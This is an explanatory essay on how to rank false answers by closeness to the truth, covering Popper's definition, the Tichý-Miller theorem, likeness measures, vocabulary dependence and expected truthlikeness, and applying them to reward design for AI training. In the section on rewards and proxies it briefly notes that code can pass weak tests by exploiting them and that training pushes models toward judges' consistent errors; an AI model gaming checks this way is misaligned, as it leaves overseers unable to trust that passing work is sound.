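# How expert communities judge which wrong answers are closer to the truth, and what this suggests for rewarding AI

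## The problem of ranking answers when nobody knows the right one

The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both wrong answers, but almost anyone would rank "nine" above "nine billion". Philosophers would say that "nine" has more *truthlikeness*, or verisimilitude, which is how close a claim or theory, true or false, comes to the whole truth about a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) opens with this example, in which ranking looks easy because everybody already has the right answer to compare against.

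Experts often have to decide which of several answers is better before anyone can check them. Physicians have had to choose between two accounts of how a disease spreads, and geologists between two ages for the Earth, and sometimes every answer on offer was false. AI developers now face the same difficulty when they score a model's work on a task that nobody can fully check. How well expert communities rank wrong answers, and what criteria they use, is therefore both a historical and an engineering question.

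These experts lack *ground truth*, which is the correct answer, available independently of the judgement being tested. Suppose five doctors vote on a diagnosis and a researcher grades each doctor against the majority. The grades measure how far each doctor agrees with the others. To find out whether the doctors were right, the researcher needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a post-mortem or the growth of a bacterium in a dish.

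### Truth, probability, fit and closeness

Being right, likely, consistent with the evidence and nearly right are different qualities in an answer, even when the question is as simple as how many planets there are. People praise answers as though these qualities were much the same.

An answer is either true or false, regardless of how much information it carries. There are eight planets, so it is true that the number is either less than or greater than nine, and false that it is nine, yet a person who wants to know the number is better off with the false answer. True answers also differ in how informative they are, since "between seven and nine" narrows the number down far more than "zero or more". Oddie notes in *Truthlikeness* that "seven" is false but closer to the truth than the ancient count of five, and also closer than the empty truth that there is some number of planets.

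Probability measures how strongly the evidence supports an answer, and the most probable answer is often worthless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* points out, "zero or more planets" has a probability of one but is not very close to the whole truth. The encyclopedia's *Expected Truthlikeness* gives the opposite example, "seven planets". Its probability is zero because everyone knows it is false, yet it is as close to the truth as a false answer about the number of planets can be.

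A small calculation makes the trouble with probability sharper. Imagine an examiner who gives one point for a true answer and nothing for a false one, and who accepts partial answers such as "eight or nine". Let $p_k$ be the probability, on the evidence, that there are exactly $k$ planets. An answer that allows a set $S$ of numbers earns its point only if the true number is in $S$, so the expected score is

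$$\sum_{k \in S} 1 \cdot p_k + \sum_{k \notin S} 0 \cdot p_k = \sum_{k \in S} p_k,$$

which is just the probability of the answer. An astronomer who gives 70% to eight, 20% to nine and 10% to ten can expect 0.7 points for "eight", 0.9 for "eight or nine" and a full point for "eight, nine or ten". The best policy is to hedge until the answer cannot be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), which sets out the argument, describes this policy as extremely conservative.

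Scoring answers on information alone works no better. Every exact number rules out equally many alternatives, so "nine billion" would score as well as "eight". In 1967 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a compromise that multiplies the information by a weight $a$, multiplies the truth value (1 or 0) by $1-a$, and adds the results. Under this rule "eight" beats "nine", but "nine" and "nine billion" both score exactly $a$. No combination of truth and information can rank one of those wrong answers above the other unless it also includes some measure of distance from the truth.

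Fit is agreement with the observations so far. Suppose an observer has established only that there are more than seven planets. The answer "a hundred" fits that observation and "seven" doesn't, but "seven" is much closer to the true number, eight. Fit is still useful evidence. If a theory explains an observation, the observation raises the theory's probability, and many realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a careful realist treats this success as at best an indicator of closeness to the truth. A theory can also be fairly close to the truth while the available evidence gives it little support, as happened with Aristarchus, who put the Sun at the centre in antiquity, and Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents drift.

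### Progress through false theories

Fallibilists hold that scientific theories, including current ones, are false or very likely to be false. A fallibilist who also believes that science aims at truth and makes progress needs the idea of closeness to the truth. If every theory in a sequence is false, no step replaced a falsehood with a truth, so the progress has to consist in getting closer. Other people can do without the idea, for instance by denying that science aims at truth or that it makes progress.

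Physicists once thought atoms were fundamental, then thought atoms were made of fundamental protons, neutrons and electrons. Both views are false if the current standard model of particles is on the right track, but the second still looks like an improvement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The standard model presumably contains errors too. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, gives an example from astronomy. Copernicus was wrong to assume circular orbits, but he was less wrong than Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre. Copernicus's model also seems better than the bare claim that planets move in orbits, even though that claim is true.

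Karl Popper was the first philosopher to try to define what makes one theory closer to the truth than another. His early work implied that inquiry progresses only by refuting theories, which leaves no way to call one refuted theory better than another. Later he wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not true, is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's, and he noted that Einstein sometimes wished to say the same. Johansson quotes Popper on this point in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) and complains that philosophers and historians of science have since largely dropped the notion of truthlikeness, partly because they confuse it with probability.

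Some philosophers measure scientific progress by something other than closeness to the truth. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan measured it by the problems a theory solves, whether or not the theory is true. Alexander Bird objects that false solutions drawn from a false theory would then count as progress. His example is Nicole Oresme, who believed in the fourteenth century that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. Bird holds instead that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, and he accommodates a false theory by saying we can know that it is approximately true. This does not help with Ptolemy's system, which nobody kept in an approximate version. It also requires margins of error that nobody knew when the theory was new. Closeness to the truth remains the more natural tool for ranking rival theories that are all false, some of them badly.

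People can estimate how close an answer is to the truth without knowing the truth. This is the reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the practical objection that closeness is useless if people can find the truth and impossible to measure if they can't. People regularly estimate quantities they cannot observe. Nobody sees a coin's tendency to land heads, for example, but a fairly small number of tosses narrows it down. Similarly, one can average an answer's closeness over the possible truths, weighting each by its probability on the evidence. This average is the answer's *expected truthlikeness*, and any faults in the evidence or the probabilities carry over to it. An expert who ranks two unproven theories is making this kind of estimate, usually without explicit numbers, and it may be a poor one.

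### Rewards, verifiers and proxies

Much of the training of AI models works by trial and score. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, a scoring procedure assigns that output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The number is the *reward*: it is what training pushes the model to increase. A *verifier* is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output, and in the simplest arrangement its verdict is the reward. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training models for long tasks, writes the objective as

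$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(x, \tau)\big], \qquad R(x, \tau) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $x$ is a task and $\tau$ is the record of what the model did and what came back. In words, training tries to raise the share of attempts that the verifier accepts.

A program can verify some kinds of work. It can compare a sum with the known result, or run software through unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the code does on chosen inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, factual questions that a database can settle, and games. There is no such check for a research plan, a long informal argument or an explanation of why an empire fell. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that the vast majority of real-world tasks can't be verified by a program. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective in creative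 writing and summarising as a hidden quality for which no verifier exists.

Open-ended answers can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees, and *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that evaluation should preserve those differences instead of reducing them to one outcome. For example, if a model is asked how many planets are in the solar system, a reward of 0 or 1 gives both "nine" and "nine billion" a 0, so a model that improves from "nine billion" to "nine" gets no credit.

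When developers cannot measure what they want, they reward a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for it. Even a check run by a program can be a proxy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says such checks remove the errors of a trained judge, and lists only one way they can fail, which is that an incorrect output can pass, as when code exploits weak tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats that failure as a major one. It rates software tests and mathematics with exact answers as fairly safe, but question answering by web search as less so, because the usual score, F1, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference and can give credit for the wrong stretch of text. Even a correct final answer may be a proxy for sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that penalises spurious steps in mathematics that a pass-or-fail reward would miss.

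Where no program can check the work, the reward has to come from somebody's judgement. Graders may apply a rubric, a written list of criteria. Or developers may train a second model on comparisons, as *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) does for search tasks. Each training example is a pair of responses with a note of which one is better. The model learns to give every response a score $r$ such that

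$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

and that score becomes the reward. Random slips in the comparisons tend to average out. A mistake that the judges make consistently does not, and training will then push the model towards it. So the reliability of rankings in the absence of ground truth matters here for much the same reason that it matters in the history of science.

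### Marking the experts in hindsight

One way to test whether expert rankings deserve trust when there is no ground truth is to study past disputes where the answer became known later. The experts in these disputes ranked the rival answers when nobody could check them, and the matter was later settled by something that did not depend on their opinion, such as a counterexample to a theorem or a clinical trial. For each dispute, one can ask which signals the experts used, how they ranked the rivals, how that ranking looks now, and what corrected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal counterpart, which estimates a past theory's closeness to the truth in the usual way but adds the currently accepted theory to the evidence.

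A ranking can be reasonable even if it is wrong about which answer is closer to the truth. Whether it was reasonable depends on the standards, rival theories and evidence the community had at the time, but an answer's closeness to the truth doesn't depend on any of these. Geologists who dismissed Wegener's theory of continental drift may deserve a good mark for their reasoning and a bad one for the result, and it would be a mistake to average the two.

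Famous cases are a selected sample. Historians retell stories of vindicated outsiders far more often than the many cases in which specialists backed the better theory, which makes experts look worse than they were. The sample also leaves out disputes that were never settled. These may include the ones experts handled worst, and omitting those would make experts look better than they were. We therefore cannot estimate how often experts err from a handful of cases, but we can learn how a particular signal misled capable people and what kind of evidence corrected them. This method also cannot cover questions that are never answered, and some AI outputs will raise such questions.

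The answer key is open to doubt too, because the "truth" used for marking is today's best theory. Many accepted theories were later rejected, so we should expect the same of current ones, according to an argument philosophers call the pessimistic induction. Some realists reply that scientists have found a more truthlike replacement for every rejected theory on a well-known list of Laudan's. This is somewhat reassuring, but the judgment that the replacements are more truthlike also relies on current theory. The philosopher Peter Vickers suggested in 2022 that future-proof science is what at least 95% of the scientific community accepts. This may be a sensible rule for other purposes, but it is partly circular for marking experts, because the key used to mark expert agreement would itself depend on expert agreement.

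The accepted number of planets depends partly on a vote. In 2006 the members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight bodies qualify. An earlier proposal, reported in *The Final IAU Resolution on the definition of 'planet' ready for voting* (2006), would have made the count twelve by keeping Pluto and admitting Ceres, Charon and 2003 UB313. Observation could also change the number. Cooper (2026), in *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet*, reports on the search for an undiscovered world beyond Neptune that might explain the odd orbits of distant bodies. Such revisions could change how some wrong answers rank. "Seven" is closer than "eleven" if the truth is eight, but further away if it is twelve. Other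 rankings would stay the same, since "nine" is closer than "nine billion" to either number.

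## What it means for a false theory to be closer to the truth

"Nine planets" is easy to rank above "nine billion" because both answers are numbers, so we can measure how far each is from the correct one. Theories are harder to rank because each makes many claims, and two false theories usually go wrong in different places. Ranking them requires a rule for weighing what each gets wrong against what it gets right. Philosophers have proposed such rules since the 1960s. The first turned out to rank no false theory above any other, and later rules disagree about some very simple cases.

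An example that the philosopher Pavel Tichý used in 1974 illustrates most of the argument. Suppose a complete description of the weather covers only whether it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, so that there are eight possible descriptions. If it is actually hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error, "cold, dry and windy" contains two, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Almost anyone would rank the three descriptions in that order, from closest to the truth to furthest from it, and a definition of closeness to the truth should give the same ranking.

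### Popper's definition

In 1963, Popper proposed comparing theories by their consequences, meaning all the sentences that follow logically from them. "Cold, rainy and windy" entails "rainy", which is true here, and "cold", which is false. Every false theory has both true and false consequences. Popper called the set of true ones its truth content and the set of false ones its falsity content.

In the wording that Johansson quotes, one theory is closer to the truth than another if its truth content, but not its falsity content, exceeds the other's, or if the other's falsity content, but not its truth content, exceeds its own. "Exceeds" means "contains all of it and something more". Writing $A_T$ and $A_F$ for the truth and falsity content of a theory $A$, we can say that $A$ is closer to the truth than $B$ if and only if

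$$(B_T \subsetneq A_T \ \text{and}\ A_F \subseteq B_F) \quad\text{or}\quad (B_T \subseteq A_T \ \text{and}\ A_F \subsetneq B_F).$$

A theory gets closer to the truth by gaining truths without gaining falsehoods, or by losing falsehoods without losing truths. Popper also suggested a numerical measure, which subtracts the amount of a theory's falsity content from the amount of its truth content.

The definition ranks true theories sensibly. They have no falsity content, so the more informative of two comparable ones is always closer to the truth. The whole truth ranks highest, and an empty truth such as "it is raining or it isn't" ranks lowest. This also distinguishes closeness to the truth from probability, since a true theory becomes less probable the more it asserts.

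### The theorem of Tichý and Miller

In 1974 Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. John Harris reached the same result that year. According to the notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* (Oddie 1986), Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but never published it. The short proof given here follows *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022).

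Let $A$ be a false theory, and let $f$ be one of its false consequences. $A$ might be closer to the truth than a rival $B$ in two ways, and each leads to a contradiction.

Suppose first that $A$ has gained a truth, so that it entails some true sentence $a$ that $B$ doesn't entail.

1. $A$ entails both $a$ and $f$, so it entails the conjunction "$a$ and $f$".
2. That conjunction is false, because $f$ is false.
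3. $B$ doesn't entail the conjunction, because any theory that entails "$a$ and $f$" also entails $a$.
4. So $A$ has a false consequence that $B$ lacks, and the gain in truth content has brought extra falsity content with it.

For example, let $A$ be "cold, rainy and windy" and $B$ be "cold, dry and still". $A$ entails the truth "rainy", which $B$ doesn't. But $A$ also entails the falsehood "rainy and cold", which $B$ doesn't entail either.

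Now suppose that $A$ has shed a falsehood, so that $B$ entails some false sentence $g$ that $A$ doesn't entail.

1. Consider the sentence "if $f$ then $g$". In standard logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true.
2. $B$ entails $g$, and therefore entails "if $f$ then $g$".
3. $A$ doesn't entail the conditional. If it did, it would also entail $g$, because it already entails $f$.
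4. So $B$ has a true consequence that $A$ lacks, and shedding the falsehood has cost $A$ a truth.

In the weather example, $B$ contains the false claim "dry" and $A$ doesn't. But that claim means $B$ entails "if it is cold, it is dry", which is true only because it isn't cold. $A$ doesn't entail this, because it describes the weather as cold and rainy.

The proof never assumes that $B$ is false, so *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* (Smith, 1984) states a stronger result. On Popper's definition, a theory can be closer to the truth than another only if it contains no false sentences. Newton's theory contains some, so it would be no closer to the truth than "it is raining or it isn't". The definition therefore cannot rank one false theory as closer to the truth than another, which is what Popper wanted it to do.

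Counting consequences doesn't fix the definition either. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one claim, there are 256 possible claims about this weather, and each of the seven wrong descriptions entails 64 true ones and 64 false ones. The difference is zero whether the description contains one error or three.

### Stronger falsehoods and relevant consequences

Popper was tempted to drop falsity content and compare truth contents alone. On this account, $A$ is closer to the truth than $B$ if it has all of $B$'s true consequences and some more. This ranks some false theories above others, but only by logical strength, which is a bad reason to call one closer to the truth. To see why, suppose $A$ and $B$ are both false and $A$ is closer. Let $f$ be a falsehood that $A$ entails, and $g$ any falsehood that $B$ entails. "If $f$ then $g$" is true because $f$ is false, and $B$ entails it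 because $B$ entails $g$. $A$ entails all of $B$'s truths, including this one, and it also entails $f$, so it entails $g$. $A$ therefore has all of $B$'s falsehoods as well as all of its truths, which makes it the logically stronger theory.

Anyone who knows that a theory is false could then improve it by adding a random claim. "There are nine planets, all of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", and "cold, dry and still" would be closer than "cold", even though both additions are false. Philosophers call this the child's play objection.

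The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this family of definitions the content approach. According to the encyclopedia, its basic fault is the assumption that closeness to the truth depends only on how much information a theory contains and whether the theory is true. Some later versions use possibilities instead of sentences. They measure a theory's distance from the truth by the possibilities that either the theory or the truth allows, but not both. Each wrong weather description allows one possibility, and the truth allows a different one. If every possibility has the same weight, all seven descriptions are equally far from the truth, as they were under Popper's count.

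The consequence approach keeps Popper's idea but counts only relevant consequences. "Rainy" should count in favour of a description and "cold" against it, but further credit for "if it is cold, it is dry" seems pointless. The simplest test of relevance admits only basic claims, such as "hot" or "dry". This gives the expected order for complete descriptions but fails for "hot or rainy", which entails no basic claim and so appears to have no content. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner use a broader test that also admits claims joined by "or". Their account ranks "hot and dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry".

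In its basic form, the consequence approach never ranks a false claim above a tautology. Schurz and Weingartner address this by assigning numerical weights to the consequences and adding them up, which works only if there are finitely many. The approach must also be extended from toy languages to ones that can express real theories. Its results also depend heavily on which claims people choose to treat as basic.

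### Distances between possibilities

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen independently proposed the likeness approach, which starts instead from the idea that some possibilities resemble the actual world more than others do. In the weather example, the natural distance between two complete descriptions is the number of questions on which they disagree, so the three wrong descriptions above are at distances one, two and three from the truth.

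An incomplete claim is harder to place, because it allows several possibilities at once. "Hot" allows the actual weather (distance 0), two possibilities with one error each, and one possibility with two errors. We need a rule that turns those four distances into a single number. One rule takes their average. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed another, the *min-sum* measure, which takes the smallest distance and the sum of all the distances, and averages these two numbers. For a claim $A$ that allows $n$ possibilities at distances $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from the truth, the two rules are

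$$\text{average}(A) = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_n}{n}, \qquad \text{min-sum}(A) = \frac{\min_i d_i + (d_1 + \dots + d_n)}{2}.$$

The minimum measures how close the claim comes to being true. The sum penalises vagueness, because each additional possibility the claim allows adds its own distance. Lower numbers are better under both rules.

| Claim | True or false | Distances of the possibilities it allows | Average | Min-sum |
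|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot and rainy | true | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hot, rainy and still | false | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hot | true | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| hot and dry | false | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| rainy or dry | true | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| cold, dry and windy | false | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cold | false | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| cold and dry | false | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
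| cold, dry and still | false | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both rules can rank a false claim closer to the truth than a true one, which Popper's definition never could. For example, "hot, rainy and still" gets two questions right and one wrong. The min-sum measure ranks it closer to the truth than "hot", which is correct but answers only one question, while the average ranks the two equally.

The rules disagree about "cold" and "cold, dry and still". Averaging puts "cold" closer to the truth, at a distance of 2 against 3. Min-sum puts "cold, dry and still" closer, at 3 against 4.5, although it is wrong on every question. This is uncomfortably similar to the child's play problem, since a forecaster who has said "cold" would improve her min-sum score by adding two more mistakes, because they also make her forecast more precise.

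Averaging also has an awkward result, since it can place a more informative true statement further from the whole truth than a less informative one. "Hot or dry" and "hot or dry or windy" are both true, and the first is more informative, but its average distance is 1.5 and the second's is about 1.43. People who think, as Popper did, that a stronger truth must always be closer will regard this as a defect.

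Counting the planets gives a reason to doubt Popper's principle. Suppose one astronomer says there are between ten and twenty planets, and another says there are nineteen or twenty. There are eight, so the second answer is clearly worse, though more precise. Now let both astronomers add "or eight" to their answers. Both answers become true, and the second is still more precise, so Popper's principle ranks it closer to the truth. It would be odd if the same small addition to both answers reversed their order. The averaging rule keeps the order, since the answers' average distances from eight are now about 6.4 and 7.7. This removes an objection to averaging, though it doesn't show that averaging is the right rule.

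Schurz and Weingartner think the main defect of the likeness approach is that, even if everybody agrees on the distances between possibilities, there are many ways to extend them to incomplete claims and apparently no objective way to choose among them. We also can't simply require one definition to satisfy everyone. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that the three approaches are compatible, "but only just", and that adding the requirements of either rival to a strong version of the likeness approach makes closeness to the truth trivial again, as it was for Popper.

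The two rules agree on all eight complete descriptions, because each rule scores a complete description by its distance from the truth. They disagree when one claim is vaguer than another. A ranking of two equally detailed theories therefore depends less on the choice of rule than a ranking of a cautious theory against a bold one.

### The same errors in another vocabulary

Miller raised an objection that applies even to complete descriptions. Suppose a community describes its weather as hot or cold, but replaces "rainy" and "windy" with two other words. Weather is *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and anyone who knows whether it is hot, rainy and windy can work out whether it is minnesotan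 and arizonan. The two vocabularies therefore seem to convey the same information. Here are the truth and three wrong descriptions in both vocabularies.

| Usual vocabulary | Errors | New vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
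| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

In the second row, the weather is cold but rainy and windy, so "hot if and only if rainy" and "hot if and only if windy" both fail. The single mistake about temperature therefore makes both of the new terms wrong as well. In the last row, all three of the usual claims are wrong, but the weather still counts as minnesotan and arizonan because "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are all false. Switching to the new terms therefore turns the best of the three wrong descriptions into the worst.

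A ranking by closeness can change when the same claims are restated in other basic concepts, a problem called *framework dependence*. Restating the claims doesn't change whether they are true. The objection also applies to real theories, because physicists can formulate Newton's theory with different basic concepts and normally treat the formulations as equivalent. If the theory's distance from the truth varied with the formulation, closeness could hardly support the realist's claim that science makes progress.

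Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. We define "minnesotan" using "if and only if", but a speaker who grew up with the new vocabulary could define "rainy" the same way, as "hot if and only if minnesotan", and would find that word as artificial as we find "minnesotan". Defenders of the likeness approach have given two main replies that rely on more than logic.

One reply is that some properties are genuine features of the world, which philosophers say "carve reality at the joints", while others are arbitrary combinations. If heat, rain and wind are the genuine properties, distances should be computed from them. David Armstrong thought that mature science identifies the genuine properties, so the basic terms of the best physical theory are the best available guess at what they are.

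People who don't know which properties are genuine may be unable to estimate closeness at all. Suppose an observer learns only that it is raining. In the usual vocabulary, she can conclude that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two descriptions differ only about the rain. She can't conclude this in the new vocabulary, because rain itself isn't one of the properties counted. If the truth is "hot, rainy and windy", the description that gets the rain wrong is closer in the new vocabulary, with two errors against three.

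The causal roles of properties might provide evidence about which ones are genuine. The observer could then weight each vocabulary by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose she knows the true weather and gives the usual vocabulary a probability $q$. The expected number of errors in "cold, rainy and windy" is $q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot 3 = 3 - 2q$. For "cold, dry and still" it is $q \cdot 3 + (1-q) \cdot 1 = 1 + 2q$. The first is smaller whenever $q$ is above one half, so she can keep the ordinary ranking without being certain that rain is more fundamental than minnesotan weather.

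Tichý himself replied that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the usual vocabulary, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ on only one question, but their supposed translations differ on all three. If a possibility's position among the others is part of what makes it that possibility, at least one of the translations must be wrong. Both rankings can then be correct, because they concern different sets of possibilities.

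This removes the contradiction but creates another problem. Suppose two teams of researchers observe the same weather, each speaking a different one of the two languages. One team conjectures "cold, rainy and windy" and the other conjectures what looks like the exact translation. The first team is then close to the truth and the second is far from it, even though neither has any reason to prefer the other's language. To avoid that result, a realist has to add that some vocabularies really are better than others, which brings back the first reply.

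So a count of errors can be objective only relative to a list of things worth counting. In a real dispute, rival theories may have different lists, and the choice of list is then part of the dispute.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

One way to choose the list is by what the errors affect. Northcott (2004), in *Approximate truth and causal strength in science*, argues that earlier accounts fail partly because two errors can be equally serious logically but have very different effects on how close a theory is to the truth. For example, ignoring air resistance is the same omission for a dropped hammer and a dropped feather, but it hardly affects the account of the hammer's fall and ruins the account of the feather's. Northcott therefore weights errors by the strength of the causes involved.

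The resulting definition in *Verisimilitude* (Northcott, 2013) is roughly that a model is approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes at work in a given situation. This definition lets us judge models of particular situations but not general theories. Northcott accepts this limit and concludes that science progresses by mastering particular problems, and that there is no sense in which science as a whole gets nearer to the truth. Popper wanted to compare general theories, such as Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity, but a practical dispute often requires only a judgment about models of a particular situation.

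The causal account gives a reason to prefer some vocabularies to others, since a term that corresponds to no cause would deserve little weight. The account is harder to apply while a dispute is open, because rival experts may disagree about which causes are strong, and each side will then weight the errors to favour its own theory.

Popper eventually gave up on formally defining closeness to the truth. In a 1982 passage that Johansson quotes, he admitted that his definition had failed, but said that people could still talk sensibly about the idea without one. Johansson defends this view with an analogy. Travellers could tell that some countries were richer than others before economists calculated national product per head, and economists still argue about which index best captures what "richer" means. They could not have that argument if the word meant nothing apart from the indexes.

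The analogy shows that an informal ranking can make sense, but it helps less when competent people rank the same theories differently. Travellers may also disagree about which of two countries is richer if one has higher incomes and the other has better schools, and they then have to say what they are counting as wealth.

### Estimating closeness when the truth is unknown

So far we have assumed that we know the truth about the weather. We have not yet fully answered the practical objection that nobody can measure closeness to the truth without already knowing it.

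Learning a single truth, such as that tomorrow will be hot, can bring someone closer to the whole truth about tomorrow. But if some of what she already believes is false, learning a truth can also take her further away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. She drops 7 and concludes that there are 100. The truth is 8, so the average distance of her belief from the truth has risen from $(1 + 92)/2 = 46.5$ to 92. Her distance on the min-sum measure also rises, from 47 to 92.

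She has reasoned correctly from true evidence and ended up further from the truth. The fault lies in her starting point, which excluded the right answer, so the evidence could only push her towards the worst of the remaining answers. A community of experts can be in the same position if every theory it takes seriously is false.

A better answer is to use expected truthlikeness, the weighted average of an answer's closeness over the possible truths. Let $C_1, C_2, \dots$ be the possible complete answers to a question. For each $C_i$, let $p_i$ be its probability on the evidence, and let $t_i$ be the truthlikeness that answer $A$ would have if $C_i$ were the truth. Then the expected truthlikeness of $A$ is

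$$p_1 t_1 + p_2 t_2 + p_3 t_3 + \cdots$$

Niiniluoto introduced the idea of expected truthlikeness in 1977. It lets us distinguish real progress, in which truthlikeness goes up, from apparent progress, in which expected truthlikeness goes up.

The person with the planets shows how much estimated distance can differ from actual distance. Suppose she began by giving 7 and 100 an even chance. She would then have estimated that the belief "7 or 100" was, on average, 46.5 from the truth. After the new evidence she is certain of 100, so she estimates her distance at zero, but her actual distance has doubled. Her estimate is wrong because she had given the true answer a probability of zero.

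Expected truthlikeness can also favour an answer that the person is sure is false. Suppose that an astronomer divides her credence evenly between 7 and 9 planets and rules out everything else, including 8. Suppose too that we measure distance by the square of the error, so that large misses count disproportionately. Lower expected distance then means higher expected truthlikeness. For the answers "8" and "7", the expected squared distances are

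$$\tfrac12(8-7)^2 + \tfrac12(8-9)^2 = 1, \qquad \tfrac12(7-7)^2 + \tfrac12(7-9)^2 = 2.$$

By symmetry, "9" also scores 2. So does "7 or 9", which she is certain is true. Whichever number is right, one of the two possibilities is at distance 0 and the other is at distance 4, and both averaging and min-sum give 2. The best answer by this standard is "8", the only number in the range that she firmly believes is wrong.

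The result depends on squaring the distance. With plain distance, "7", "8" and "9" all have an expected distance of 1, so she has no reason to choose "8", which she knows is false. Whether squaring is appropriate depends on what the answer is for. A host who expects either seven or nine guests may sensibly set eight places, but a courier with a parcel for either number 7 or number 9 gains nothing by leaving it at number 8.

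The astronomer who says "8" is giving the answer she expects to be closest, which isn't the same as reporting what she believes. This is an example of a wider conflict. Oddie has also argued that giving credit for closeness is incompatible with scoring rules under which people do best by reporting their real probabilities.

In favourable conditions, more evidence eventually corrects these estimates. One model, drawing on work by Jaakko Hintikka, describes a world with a limited number of kinds of thing. As observations accumulate and no new kinds appear, the probability that the observed kinds are the only ones approaches one. If the evidence eventually includes examples of every existing kind, the expected truthlikeness of any claim approaches its actual truthlikeness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have developed this result in detail only for simple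 languages, which can describe the properties of individual things but not the relations between them. The result also concerns the long run, and most experts have to rank theories well before then.

### Scoring claims against measurements

A recent proposal gives up the whole truth as a target and scores individual claims against measurements instead. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, assigns each quantitative claim a number between 0 and 1. If the claim gives a quantity the value $\mu$, the measured value is $e$, and $s$ is a scale that says how large an error has to be before the claim loses all credit, then the score is

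$$V = 1 - \min\left\{1, \frac{|\mu - e|}{s}\right\}.$$

The score for a description with several claims is the average of the claims' scores, weighted by each claim's relevance to the question. It estimates how well the claims fit the facts, not the probability that the description is true or its distance from the complete truth. A theory that makes two accurate claims and ignores everything else can score very highly. Romero therefore recommends reporting separately how much of the question a theory covers.

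Relevance weights help prevent a report from raising its score by adding accurate but irrelevant claims. Suppose a laboratory report predicts an electrical resistance of 10 ohms, and the measured value is 100 ohms. With a scale of 100 ohms, the prediction scores 0.1. If the report also gives nine perfectly accurate measurements of marks on the specimen holder, a plain average rises to 0.91, although the resistance prediction is as bad as before. Giving the nine irrelevant claims a weight of zero brings the score back to 0.1. However, many claims with small positive weights can still outweigh an important error.

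Romero acknowledges that much depends on the assessor's choices. In one example, two descriptions each predict the resistances of two components that measure 100 and 200 ohms.

| Description | First component | Second component | Score, errors scaled by measured value | Score, errors scaled by operating range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 ohms | 240 ohms | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| B | 98 ohms | 250 ohms | 0.865 | 0.87 |

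B is more accurate on the first component and less accurate on the second. If we express each error as a fraction of the measured value, B is closer to the truth overall. If we express it as a fraction of the component's operating range, which is 200 ohms wide for both, A is closer. Both scales are defensible. The relevance weights can also change the order, since on the first scale B is closer only if the first component has more than 5/13 of the total weight.

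Restating a claim can also change the score, much as in Miller's example. The claim that the second resistance is 240 ohms is equivalent to two claims combined, that it is at least 240 and that it is at most 240. Since the measured value is 200, "at most 240" is correct and earns full marks, while "at least 240" earns 0.8. If the assessor counts these as two claims instead of one, description A's score rises from 0.85 to 0.9 even though its content is unchanged. Romero's remedy is to fix the list of basic claims before comparing theories and to justify the choice. This stops people from manipulating the score, but it doesn't show that the list is right.

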